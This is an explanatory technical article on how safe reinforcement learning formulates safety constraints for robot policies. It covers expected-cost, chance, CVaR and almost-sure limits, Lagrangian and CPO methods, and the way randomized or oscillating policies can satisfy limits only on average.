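# Hard, probabilistic and expected-cost safety constraints in reinforcement learning

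## What a safety constraint on a policy says

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the software that drives a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts toward behavior that earns more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a requirement about harm, which engineers can write as a limit on average cost, on the probability of failure or on the average of the worst outcomes, or as a ban that must hold with probability one. A robot can meet one of these requirements while violating the others.

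### The robot and its episode cost

An example is the Car, a simulated robot from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of environments for measuring how well learning agents respect safety limits. The Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a task in which it must reach a goal while avoiding eight randomly placed hazards. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which builds on Safety Gym, hazards are areas that incur a cost when the robot enters them. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a common cost of 1 for each time step the robot is inside a hazard, so the total cost is the number of time steps spent in hazards.

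At each time step t the Car is in a state sₜ (its position and speed, the readings of its proximity sensors, the location of the goal) and takes an action aₜ (a command to its wheels). The policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses an action in each state. A run, or episode, begins in some starting state and lasts T steps. Every step yields a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), here for progress toward the goal, and a safety cost c(sₜ, aₜ). The episode cost is the sum

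C = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁).

Most work in the field starts from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which the agent maximizes expected reward subject to limits on expected cumulative cost. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

C varies from run to run even when the policy stays fixed, because the hazards may be in different places, a wheel may slip, or the policy itself may pick actions at random. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a method for detecting rare high-cost runs, treats C as a random variable whose distribution depends on the policy. A safety constraint is a condition on that distribution, or on the distribution of some other quantity the engineer measures in each run.

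### Three choices behind every constraint

A safety constraint can limit the cost at a single step, such as the Car's current speed, a sum over the run, or the occurrence of an event, such as a collision at any point in the run. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives an example of a constraint on a sum, in which an electric car's total energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station.

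A total cost of 10 could come from ten separate brief contacts with a hazard's edge or from ten consecutive steps in the middle of one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticizes the usual cost limit partly for this reason and proposes a metric based on the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. A policy may also incur a cost before any harm occurs. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot incurs a cost once it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and the episode ends at a shorter collision distance. A limit on that cost restricts near misses as well as crashes.

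The engineer next decides whether to summarize the distribution by its mean, its probability of exceeding some level, the average of its upper tail, or its maximum. The meaning of each summary depends on the quantity measured. If the quantity is 1 in runs with a collision and 0 in the rest, its mean is the probability of a collision. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to write both cumulative-cost limits and collision-probability limits as limits on the expected value of some function of the whole run. It also stresses that a suitable cost limit can imply the probability limit, but a policy that meets the probability limit may still violate that cost limit.

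The remaining decision is which sources of randomness to average over. Mestres and colleagues take their expectation jointly over the starting state, the policy's random actions and the environment's transitions. Averaging over all three can hide high costs in particular cases. Suppose the Car incurs a cost of 100 in one room layout out of ten and none in the other nine. The average cost over layouts is 10, but the owner of the costly room faces a cost of 100 every time. To protect that owner, an engineer has to impose the limit separately for each starting layout.

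Learning adds another source of randomness, because the final policy depends on the data the agent happened to collect. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats this separately from the randomness of operation. Its constraint limits the expected cost over starting states and process noise (random disturbances to the robot's motion). The paper's theorem is that, with high probability over the learning process, every policy the algorithm selects satisfies this constraint. The constraint limits only the mean cost, so the theorem does not guarantee that every run costs at most d, as the paper points out.

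### Four constraints

With C as the measured quantity and d as the budget, the main constraints are these.

| Constraint | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | Over many runs, the average cost stays within the budget |
| Chance | P(C > d) ≤ δ | At most a fraction δ of runs go over the budget |
| CVaR | CVaRα(C) ≤ d | The worst fraction α of runs cost at most d on average |
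| Almost sure | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | Under the assumed model, runs over the budget have probability zero |

A chance constraint can also limit the probability of an event other than exceeding the budget, such as entering a hazard at any time during the run.

CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, needs a more exact definition. The value at risk, VaRα(C), is the smallest cost level that C exceeds with probability at most α. CVaR averages these levels over all tail sizes from 0 to α:

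CVaRα(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaRᵤ(C) du.

One can approximate CVaR by sorting a large number of runs by cost, keeping the highest-cost fraction α, and taking their mean cost. The meaning of α varies between papers. In the table, as in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), α is the size of the tail, so a smaller α focuses on rarer events. In the 2026 robot navigation paper, CVaR instead averages the worst 1 − α of episodes.

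### Three policies with the same mean

Suppose the budget is 25 and the engineers must choose among three policies. Policy 1 costs 10 in every run. Policy 2 costs 100 in 10% of runs and nothing otherwise. Policy 3 costs 10,000 in 0.1% of runs and nothing otherwise. (A cost of that size requires a signal that charges far more than 1 for a serious crash.)

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
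| Mean cost | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of exceeding 25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR at α = 0.001 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Maximum cost | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

All three have expected costs below the constraint's limit. Eckel and colleagues describe the general problem that a limit on expected cost does not distinguish infrequent severe events from frequent mild ones. Chemingui and colleagues similarly object that a policy can meet such a limit by offsetting rare catastrophes with many safe runs. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) cites the same weakness as a reason to use chance constraints.

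However, a chance constraint does not always help. With δ = 1%, policy 2 fails because one run in ten goes over budget. Policy 3 is the most destructive of the three, but it passes with a violation probability ten times lower than the limit, because P(C > 25) treats a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 10,000. Lowering δ to 0.05% excludes policy 3 but still allows a policy with a cost of 1,000,000 in one run out of 100,000, which also has a mean cost of 10.

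Some methods deliberately use a cost signal that ignores the size of a violation. *SteinGate* divides the episode cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. Chemingui and colleagues argue that, once a run exceeds the budget, the size of the excess matters less than the violation itself. The cap is reasonable where every violation is about equally bad, but in the example it would make policy 3 look a hundred times safer than policy 2.

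CVaR takes the size of the excess into account, but the result depends on α. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs under policy 3 consists of 0.1% of all runs at a cost of 10,000 and 9.9% at zero, which gives an average of 100. Policy 2 has the same CVaR. When α falls below 0.1, policy 3 has the higher value. Its CVaR is 200 at α = 0.05 and 10,000 at α = 0.001, while policy 2's is still 100 at both levels. With a budget of 25, a CVaR constraint at any of these three levels admits only policy 1, as does the almost-sure constraint.

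### Almost surely, and in every outcome

An event happens "almost surely" when its probability is one under the assumed model. This is weaker than a guarantee for every outcome, because it allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. If the model draws the Car's starting position from a continuous range, each exact point has probability zero, so a policy that fails only from one such point still satisfies the almost-sure constraint. When only finitely many runs are possible, each with positive probability, the two guarantees are equivalent.

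The dependence on the model matters more in practice. If engineers modeled a dry floor, their almost-sure guarantee covers only dry floors. A worst-case constraint requires the limit to hold for every outcome in a stated set, such as every amount of wheel slip up to 5%, whatever the outcome's probability. Its guarantee is also limited to that set.

"Worst case" can also refer to a set of models. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes its expected reward under the least favorable transition probabilities in a given set. The criterion within each model is still a mean. A limit on expected cost that must hold for every model in the set is stricter than a limit for only one of them, but policy 3 could still satisfy it if its crash probability were 0.1% in every model.

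### How the formulations relate

Researchers also use constraints other than the four above. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common formulations and examines which of them are equivalent. In the list below, cₜ is the cost at step t and dₜ is a limit that may change from step to step. The survey discounts cumulative costs so that later steps have less weight, but the list omits the discount factor for readability.

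| No. | Formulation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected cumulative cost | E[C] ≤ d |
| 2 | State constraint | Expected number of steps in unsafe states ≤ d |
| 3 | Joint chance constraint | P(any unsafe state during the run) ≤ δ |
| 4 | Expected cost per step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ at every step |
| 5 | Almost-sure cumulative cost | P(C ≤ d) = 1 |
| 6 | Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 at every step |
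| 7 | Almost-sure cost per step, changing limit | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 at every step |

In the survey's terms, formulation A can be transformed into formulation B if, for every constraint of form A, some constraint of form B allows exactly the same policies. B is a conservative approximation of A if some constraint of form B allows only policies that the constraint of form A also allows.

Charging a cost of 1 in each unsafe state turns formulation 2 into formulation 1. Formulation 6 is the special case of formulation 7 in which the limit never changes. The other transformations use the remaining budget. Let ηₜ be the budget left before step t, so that η₀ = d and, without discounting, ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ − cₜ. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within d exactly when no single step costs more than the budget left before it. For example, if a Car with a budget of 25 has already incurred a cost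 of 22, its next step may cost at most 3. The survey uses this to turn formulation 5 into formulation 7, with ηₜ as the changing limit, and formulation 1 into formulation 4, with the expected value of ηₜ as the limit.

In the almost-sure pair, ηₜ depends on the run so far, which the agent can track, whereas in the expected-cost pair the limit depends on the policy being examined. Fixed limits would not work for the expected-cost pair. Suppose a task has two steps and a total budget of 1. One policy has an expected cost of 1 in the first step and 0 in the second, and another has the reverse. Both meet the budget, so any fixed per-step limits that admit both must be at least 1 each. Those limits also admit a policy with an expected cost of 1 in both steps, for a total of 2. The survey's equivalence therefore holds for each policy separately and does not give per-step limits that an engineer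 could set in advance.

The formulations fall into two families, with formulation 4 as the general case for expectations and formulation 7 as the general case for almost-sure limits. Formulation 3, the joint chance constraint, is somewhat separate from both. The survey uses the union bound to show that formulation 4 is a conservative approximation of formulation 3, and notes that most earlier work approximates the joint chance constraint because solving it directly is hard.

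The earlier paper *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) placed the state constraint under formulation 7, whereas the survey places it among the expectations. The 2023 proof defines the per-step cost as the probability, under the policy, of being in an unsafe state. Because that cost is already an average, keeping it below a limit almost surely does not keep the robot out of unsafe states almost surely. The survey's placement is clearer. Neither work includes CVaR in its scheme, and the 2023 paper explicitly excludes it from its scope.

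### Safety during training and after convergence

A constraint also needs a defined starting point. Many algorithms aim to satisfy it only once learning has converged on a final policy, and may break it before then. Others aim to satisfy it with every policy the agent tries. Vignola and colleagues write this stronger requirement as E[C] ≤ d for the policy of each training episode, under the robot's true dynamics, which the agent does not yet know. The distinction matters little in a simulator but a great deal for a robot that learns among people. Ray, Achiam and Amodei say in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a robot should never injure anyone while exploring. Learning from a fixed set of recorded data avoids the problem during training, because the agent does not act in the world.

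Safety during training requires some prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues assume that the engineers already have at least one policy that keeps expected cost below the budget, with a margin, under every model they consider plausible. Without such an assumption, they argue, nobody can certify any policy as safe. Mestres and colleagues give a guarantee that also depends on the first policy. If that policy satisfies the constraint, any later violation stays within a bound with high probability. The bound grows with the bias of the estimates and shrinks as the agent collects more runs per update. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation decays toward the same bound. The probability that the guarantee fails grows in proportion to the number of updates it covers.

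Wachi and colleagues (2023) tested the difference on the Car's goal task and on the same task with a simpler robot. Their algorithm, MASE, estimates the safety cost of each action with a margin of error, and takes only actions whose estimated cost plus that margin is within the limit. When no such action exists, it triggers an emergency stop that returns the robot to its starting state, and penalizes the step that led there. MASE satisfied the constraint in every episode. TRPO, which optimizes only reward, violated it during training and after convergence, as did CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, two methods for expected-cost limits. Sauté RL, which is designed for almost-sure limits, violated it in some episodes.

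The comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian because they constrain the mean cost, which can stay within the limit even when a single episode exceeds it. MASE earned less reward than the other methods after convergence, and it relies on an emergency stop that the MASE paper describes as expensive or unsuitable in remote and hazardous places.

Safety during training is also no stronger than the constraint the engineers impose. Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 runs and every policy it tries behaves like policy 3. The agent satisfies E[C] ≤ 25 throughout training, but the probability that at least one run has a cost of 10,000 is about 63%.

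## Limits on expected cumulative cost

Let R be the total reward of a run. The standard constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) problem is to find the policy that

maximizes E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

An engineer can add more limits of the same kind, such as one on time spent in hazards and another on energy use. Researchers usually multiply the reward and cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This keeps the sums finite when a run has no fixed end, but it gives later failures less weight.

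### Why it became the default

Ray and colleagues called the CMDP the "de-facto standard" in 2019 and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. An engineer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but cannot calculate in advance which penalty will produce a desired mean cost, such as 25. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behavior, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning the task at all.

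The range of penalties that work can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a strip narrower than the circle. The robot incurred very large costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) showed that penalties and constraints lead to the same set of best trade-offs between task performance and safety in their setting. They still prefer constraints, because the relationship between a penalty and the resulting safety level is complicated, and stating the desired level is often much simpler.

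The formulation is also mathematically convenient, because expected cost has the same form as expected reward. Let V_c(s) be the expected cost from state s to the end of the run. It satisfies

V_c(s) = E[c(s, a) + γV_c(s′)],

where a is the action the policy takes and s′ is the next state. This is the equation that reinforcement learning algorithms already solve for reward, with c in place of r. The formulas for how expected reward changes with the policy's parameters carry over in the same way. The probability of exceeding the budget has no such equation in the state alone, because it also depends on how much cost the run has already incurred.

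### Visit frequencies and the linear program

Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times in a run that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected cost is then a weighted sum,

E[C] = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a),

and the expected reward is the same sum with r in place of c. Only the average number of visits counts, however unevenly they are spread over the runs.

Both sums are linear in x, so one can search over visit frequencies instead of policies. The frequencies must be ones that some policy could produce. Let μ(s′) be the probability of starting in state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving there from s after action a. The problem becomes

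maximize Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d,
- Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The middle condition requires expected visits to each state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted expected arrivals from all states. The objective and all the conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. Dividing the solution's x(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the policy's probability of choosing a in s.

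Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* develops this reduction for finite problems. *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) proves a version for total costs over an infinite horizon. Under some technical conditions, if the linear program has an optimal solution, its value equals the best value of the control problem, and a policy that applies the same rule at every step achieves that value. The rule may have to choose between actions at random.

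A problem with 1,000 states and 5 actions needs 5,000 variables and 1,001 main constraints, so it is easy to solve. The simulated humanoid used by Achiam and colleagues has a state made up of 102 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into only ten levels would give 10¹⁰² states, so researchers train neural networks instead.

### The Lagrangian method

Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual. In the dual of a CMDP, the cost limit becomes a price λ per unit of cost. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that under appropriate conditions there is no gap between the optimal values of the two programs. The Lagrangian method looks for the right price by trial and error, using the function

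L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

The agent changes its policy π to increase L, and the algorithm changes the multiplier λ to decrease it. As Wachi and colleagues point out, expected cumulative reward and cost add up in a simple way, so the agent can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with r − λc as its reward. One round has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and averages their costs.
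2. It adjusts the policy to earn more of the combined reward r − λc.
3. The algorithm sets λ to max(0, λ + learning rate × (average cost − d)).

Suppose the budget is 25, λ starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.01, the value Achiam and colleagues used for their reported results.

| Round | Average cost | Excess over 25 | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
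| 3 | 20 | −5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra unit of reward and adds 4 units of expected cost. At λ = 0.20, its net value is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the agent takes it. At λ = 0.25, its net value is 0 and the agent is indifferent. At λ = 0.30, its net value is −0.2, and the agent learns to avoid it.

The multiplier update uses only the difference between the mean cost and the budget as information about safety. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) stress in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that two policies with the same mean cost therefore produce the same violation, however different their cost distributions. For example, a policy that costs 45 in every run and one that costs 450 in a tenth of runs and nothing otherwise both raise λ by 0.20.

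The three policies from the previous section all have a mean cost of 10, 15 below the budget, so the update lowers λ from 0.25 to 0.10 for each of them. The agent will then give up less reward to avoid cost, even if its policy causes a crash with a cost of 10,000 in one run out of a thousand. The policy step does not correct this, because the penalty λE[C] is also the same for all three.

The multiplier also reacts late. It accumulates past excesses, so it can still be low when the agent discovers a rewarding but costly behavior. The four-legged robot, for example, roughly satisfied the constraint until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could increase. Starting with a very high λ of 1,000 kept simpler agents within the limit but could substantially reduce their reward. Achiam and colleagues conclude that this kind of method gives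 a guarantee only for the policy at convergence, not for the policies before it.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to control the expected cost at every update. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch each time, so the multiplier doesn't need a learning rate.

The main difficulty is that the agent has data only from its current policy, but has to know what a new policy would cost before running it. CPO uses the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which is the change in expected future cost if the agent takes action a in state s once, instead of following its current policy there, and then returns to that policy. The estimated cost of a new policy is

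current expected cost + (average cost advantage of the new policy's actions) / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the states that the current policy visits. CPO then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, subject to two limits. The estimated cost must be at most d, and the new policy must stay inside a trust region around the current one. The trust region contains every policy whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, is at most a small number κ.

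The trust region is necessary because a new policy visits different states from the old one. Changing an action at one step can change every state that follows, so the cost estimate becomes less reliable as the policies diverge. Achiam and colleagues proved that after an exact update

E[C] ≤ d + √(2κ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The bound is relative to d rather than to the previous policy's cost, so the permitted violation does not accumulate across updates.

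The bound is very loose, though. The experiments used γ = 0.995 and κ = 0.01, which makes the permitted violation about 5,629ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200. The four-legged robot had a budget of 10 in the circle task, so the bound rules out no policy there unless ε is below about 0.034. Limiting the violation to 1 would require an ε below 0.0002.

The paper calls this a bound on "worst-case constraint violation", and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO in similar terms. "Worst case" here refers to the error in estimating the new policy's mean cost, so the bound does not limit the cost of the worst run.

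Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update, which guarantees that every policy satisfies the expected-cost limit if the initial one does. This update adds a penalty to the estimated cost for any divergence from the current policy. When γ is close to 1, the penalty is so large that the agent may learn very slowly. CPO allows larger steps, which may violate the limit.

The practical version of CPO departs further from the theorem. It replaces the reward and cost estimates with linear approximations and the trust region with a quadratic one. It calculates these from sampled runs, using neural networks to estimate the advantages. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet the limits. If errors have pushed the policy so far over the cost limit that no step within the trust region can bring it back, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. The theorem does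 not cover this recovery step, because it assumes an update that has no solution in this case.

To leave a margin for these errors, Achiam and colleagues added a term to the cost in most tasks, based on the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps. In their experiments, CPO kept the average cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often overshot or overcorrected. Most of that comparison measured the cost with the added term, which is what CPO was constraining. In a separate test without the added term, CPO still nearly met the original limit.

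CPO did less well on harder tasks. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, were surprised that it performed poorly in Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) writes that these results led him to improve the multiplier update instead. His PID Lagrangian methods borrow from the controllers used in thermostats and autopilots. Besides accumulating past excesses, they respond to the current excess and to how quickly the cost is rising. This reduced the oscillations and made training much more stable.

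### From the exact optimum to a trained network

For a finite problem with known transition probabilities, solving the linear program gives a policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d. If the limit affects the solution, the optimal policy's expected cost is exactly d, because a policy with a lower expected cost could be changed to earn more reward while staying within the limit.

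A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap between the constrained problem and its dual becomes arbitrarily small if the class of policies is rich enough, but the class a particular network can represent may not be. Even without a gap, training may stop at a policy that is far from optimal. Tetteh and Fleming note that with neural networks the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that even the mean constraint is met.

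Tetteh and Fleming's measurements support this. On a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot must reach a goal among hazards, with a cost budget of 25, four expected-cost methods (three of them Lagrangian) had mean costs between 47 and 55. CPO's mean cost was 19, but its worst runs were far over budget, and its average reward was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the three best-performing methods. Tetteh and Fleming had only three or four training runs per method. They also tested each policy without its random variation in actions, so the tested behavior was not quite the behavior the algorithms had constrained, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain mean costs of about twice the budget.

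Sampling causes particular trouble when harm is rare. Policy 3 crashes in 0.1% of runs, at a cost of 10,000 each time. Suppose the agent estimates the policy's mean cost from batches of 100 runs. About 90% of batches contain no crash and have an average cost of zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, each of these batches lowers λ by 0.25, or to zero if λ is below 0.25. A batch with one crash has an average cost of 100 and raises λ by 0.75. The estimate is correct on average, but in most rounds the algorithm reduces the penalty based on a batch that contains no crashes.

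The expectation also averages over room layouts, so it holds only for the mix of layouts used in training. Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 5 in open rooms and 85 in cluttered ones. If a quarter of the training rooms are cluttered, its overall expected cost is 25. If half the rooms in a customer's building are cluttered, the expected cost there rises to 45, even though the policy behaves the same way in any given room.

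### Harms that add up

For many costs, the mean is the right quantity to limit. Altman's book describes controllers that minimize one cost while keeping others within limits, a problem that arises in many fields of engineering. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes counting cost over a whole run as natural in applications such as robot motion planning and resource allocation.

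Energy is a good example of a cost to limit in expectation. Suppose a company's robots make 10,000 delivery runs a year, each using an average of 25 units of electricity with a standard deviation of 5. If the runs are independent, the yearly total averages 250,000 units with a standard deviation of 500, or 0.2%. One run that uses 35 units does no lasting harm, because five runs at 23 units make up for it. Requiring every run to stay below 25 would force the robots to turn down useful work without benefiting the company. The same is true of tire wear if the company pays for replacements in proportion to use, and of delay if customers care about the average waiting time.

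The same quantity may need a different constraint in another setting. An electric car's battery limit has to apply to each trip, because energy saved on other trips does not help a stranded car. The calculation for the delivery robots also depends on energy use being independent from run to run. If a cold spell raises energy use on every run in the same month, the total varies much more.

Policy 3's total cost is far less predictable, even over many runs. Over 10,000 runs, its expected total cost is 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 31,600, or 32% of the expected total. If the cost of 10,000 represents an injured person, low costs in the other runs do not offset the injury.

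## Randomized policies and limits met only on average

*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains that when an agent has one reward to maximize and no limits, under mild conditions some deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, does as well as any random one. With a limit on expected cost, however, the best policy that meets the limit may have to choose at random between two options. The average cost of the two outcomes is then within the limit, but the cost of the worse one is not.

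### A coin toss at the optimum

Suppose a robot makes one choice per run and has a budget of 10. The safe action gives a reward of 1 at no cost, and the risky action gives a reward of 2 at a cost of 100. Only one deterministic policy meets the budget, which is to play safe every time for a reward of 1. If the robot instead takes the risky action with probability p, then

E[R] = 1 + p and E[C] = 100p.

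The budget allows any p up to 0.1, so the optimum is p = 0.1, with an expected reward of 1.1. One run in ten then costs 100, ten times the budget of 10, and the other nine cost nothing.

The extra reward from randomizing is small here, but the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that excluding randomized policies can reduce reward by as much as the difference between the best and worst policies.

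The Lagrangian method runs into difficulty at this optimum. When λ is below 0.01, the risky action's combined reward of 2 − 100λ is greater than 1, so the agent always takes it, and when λ is above 0.01, the agent always plays safe. The expected cost therefore jumps from 100 to 0 as λ passes 0.01, skipping 10. At exactly 0.01 both actions are worth 1, so every value of p, including p = 1, gives the same combined reward. The blog post concludes that knowing the right multiplier isn't enough, because an agent that maximizes r − λc may still choose a policy that breaks the limit.

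The best probability of taking an action can also depend on where runs begin. In the post's example, a robot that starts in the left state can stay there and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 but subtracts 1 from a safety score. A robot that starts in the right state earns 1 and adds 1 to the score. The average score must not fall below zero, and only the first step counts. If 60% of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right in two-thirds of those runs. If 80% start on the left, it moves right in only a quarter of them, because fewer runs start on the right and offset the loss in safety score.

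### At most one extra action per limit

In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) derived the general form of the optimal policy under one limit on long-run average cost. They showed that as λ rises, the average cost of the best policy for r − λc never rises. If that cost equals the limit at some λ, a deterministic policy is optimal. Otherwise, the cost jumps from above the limit to below it at some λ, where two deterministic policies, one on each side of the limit, are equally good for r − λc. An optimal policy then chooses between the two at random at every step, with probabilities that make the average cost equal the limit.

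The proof assumes a finite number of states, one of which the system can reach from every other state under any deterministic policy. It also assumes that some deterministic policy stays strictly below the limit. In a note added before publication, Beutler and Ross report the stronger result that the policy needs to randomize in at most one state.

Ross extended this to m limits in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, showing that an optimal policy never has to randomize in more than m states. Feinberg and Shwartz proved a similar bound for discounted rewards and costs in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, where the policy needs at most m more actions than a deterministic one. Altman's book also contains a bound of this kind, and *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials*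 (2024) applies it to trials that adjust treatment as results come in.

For a finite problem, the number follows from the linear program. The earlier example with 1,000 states and one limit had 1,001 main constraints, and a standard result guarantees an optimal solution with at most 1,001 positive visit frequencies. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one positive frequency. At most one is then left for a second action, so the robot behaves deterministically in at least 999 states.

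The bound does not limit how much harm the remaining coin toss can cause. The robot may pass through that one state in every run, and the toss may determine whether the robot incurs a cost of 100.

### A new toss for each decision, or one for each machine

A randomized policy can choose at random at every decision, or choose a deterministic policy at random once and then follow it. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum show in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that, with m limits, an optimal policy can be obtained by choosing once among at most m + 1 deterministic policies. These policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) uses the same kind of initial random choice for choosing repeatedly among uncertain options.

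The two approaches can have the same expected reward and cost but very different distributions of cost. Suppose each run now has ten identical decisions, each risky action costs 10, and the budget is still 10 per run. The probability of choosing the risky policy or action is 0.1 in every row below.

| Time of the coin toss | Mean cost per run | Runs over budget | Mean cost of the worst tenth of runs | One machine's long-run average |
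|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 10 | 26% | 28.5 | 10 |
| Start of every run | 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Once, at deployment | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 for one machine in ten, 0 for the others |

Tossing at every decision causes more violations, but they are much smaller. If each machine instead tosses once, at deployment, a company with 100 machines should expect about ten to take the risky action every time. Each of those machines has a cost of 100 in every run, while an audit of the whole fleet still finds an average near 10.

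The probabilities used to mix policies can differ from the probabilities of actions at each step. Suppose a robot waits at a crossing, crosses with probability 0.1 at each step, and never returns once it has crossed. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted totals are 4.74 waits and 0.53 crossings. A robot that crosses at once has a discounted total of one crossing, and a robot that waits forever has a discounted total of ten waits. By the formula of Denardo and colleagues, a mixture of these two policies has the same expected totals as the original policy only if 53% of robots cross at once and 47% wait forever.

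A policy can meet a limit on average without randomness. For a single limit on long-run average cost, Ross also found an optimal policy that uses a fixed rotation instead of random choice, and *Time-sharing policies for controlled Markov chains* proposes a similar alternation between policies. The one-choice robot could take the risky action in every tenth run. Its average cost would be 10, but every tenth run would still have a cost of 100.

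As with the delivery robots' energy use, averaging is harmless when each cost is small and the choice comes up often. Beutler and Ross were thinking of communication systems and computers, which handle huge numbers of messages or jobs in a short time. Suppose a network is allowed to send 10% of its messages by a slower route and chooses each message's route at random. Out of a million messages, about 100,000 take the slower route, with a standard deviation of only 300, and frequent users all have about the same share of their messages delayed.

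This defense depends on a new draw for each message, so it does not cover a single draw that puts one user on the slow route permanently. It also fails for harms that gains elsewhere cannot offset. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sauté RL* that a self-driving car that stays in its lane only on average could cause a catastrophe.

### Violations that cancel during training

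The Lagrangian method can produce the same averaging across training rounds. Suppose the one-choice robot starts with λ = 0.0095 and a learning rate of 0.0001, and finds the best policy for the current λ in each round. It first takes the risky action. The cost of 100 is 90 over budget, so λ rises to 0.0185. The robot then takes the safe action for nine rounds, and λ falls by 0.001 per round. This brings λ back to 0.0095, and the cycle repeats.

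Over each cycle, the average cost is 10 and the average reward is 1.1, which matches the optimum, but no individual policy does. Nine earn too little, and the tenth has a cost of ten times the budget. If the engineers keep the policy from the last round, the robot will either always take the safe action or always take the risky one, depending on when they stop training.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is a general weakness of the standard methods that update the policy and the multiplier in turn. The usual guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the training rounds, while the latest policy may keep oscillating around the optimum. If each machine were given one policy drawn this way, some machines would again have a permanently unsafe policy.

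Researchers measure violations during training with a quantity called regret. If the policy used in episode k has expected cost E[Cₖ], then over K episodes

weak regret = Σ (E[Cₖ] − d),

strong regret = Σ max(0, E[Cₖ] − d).

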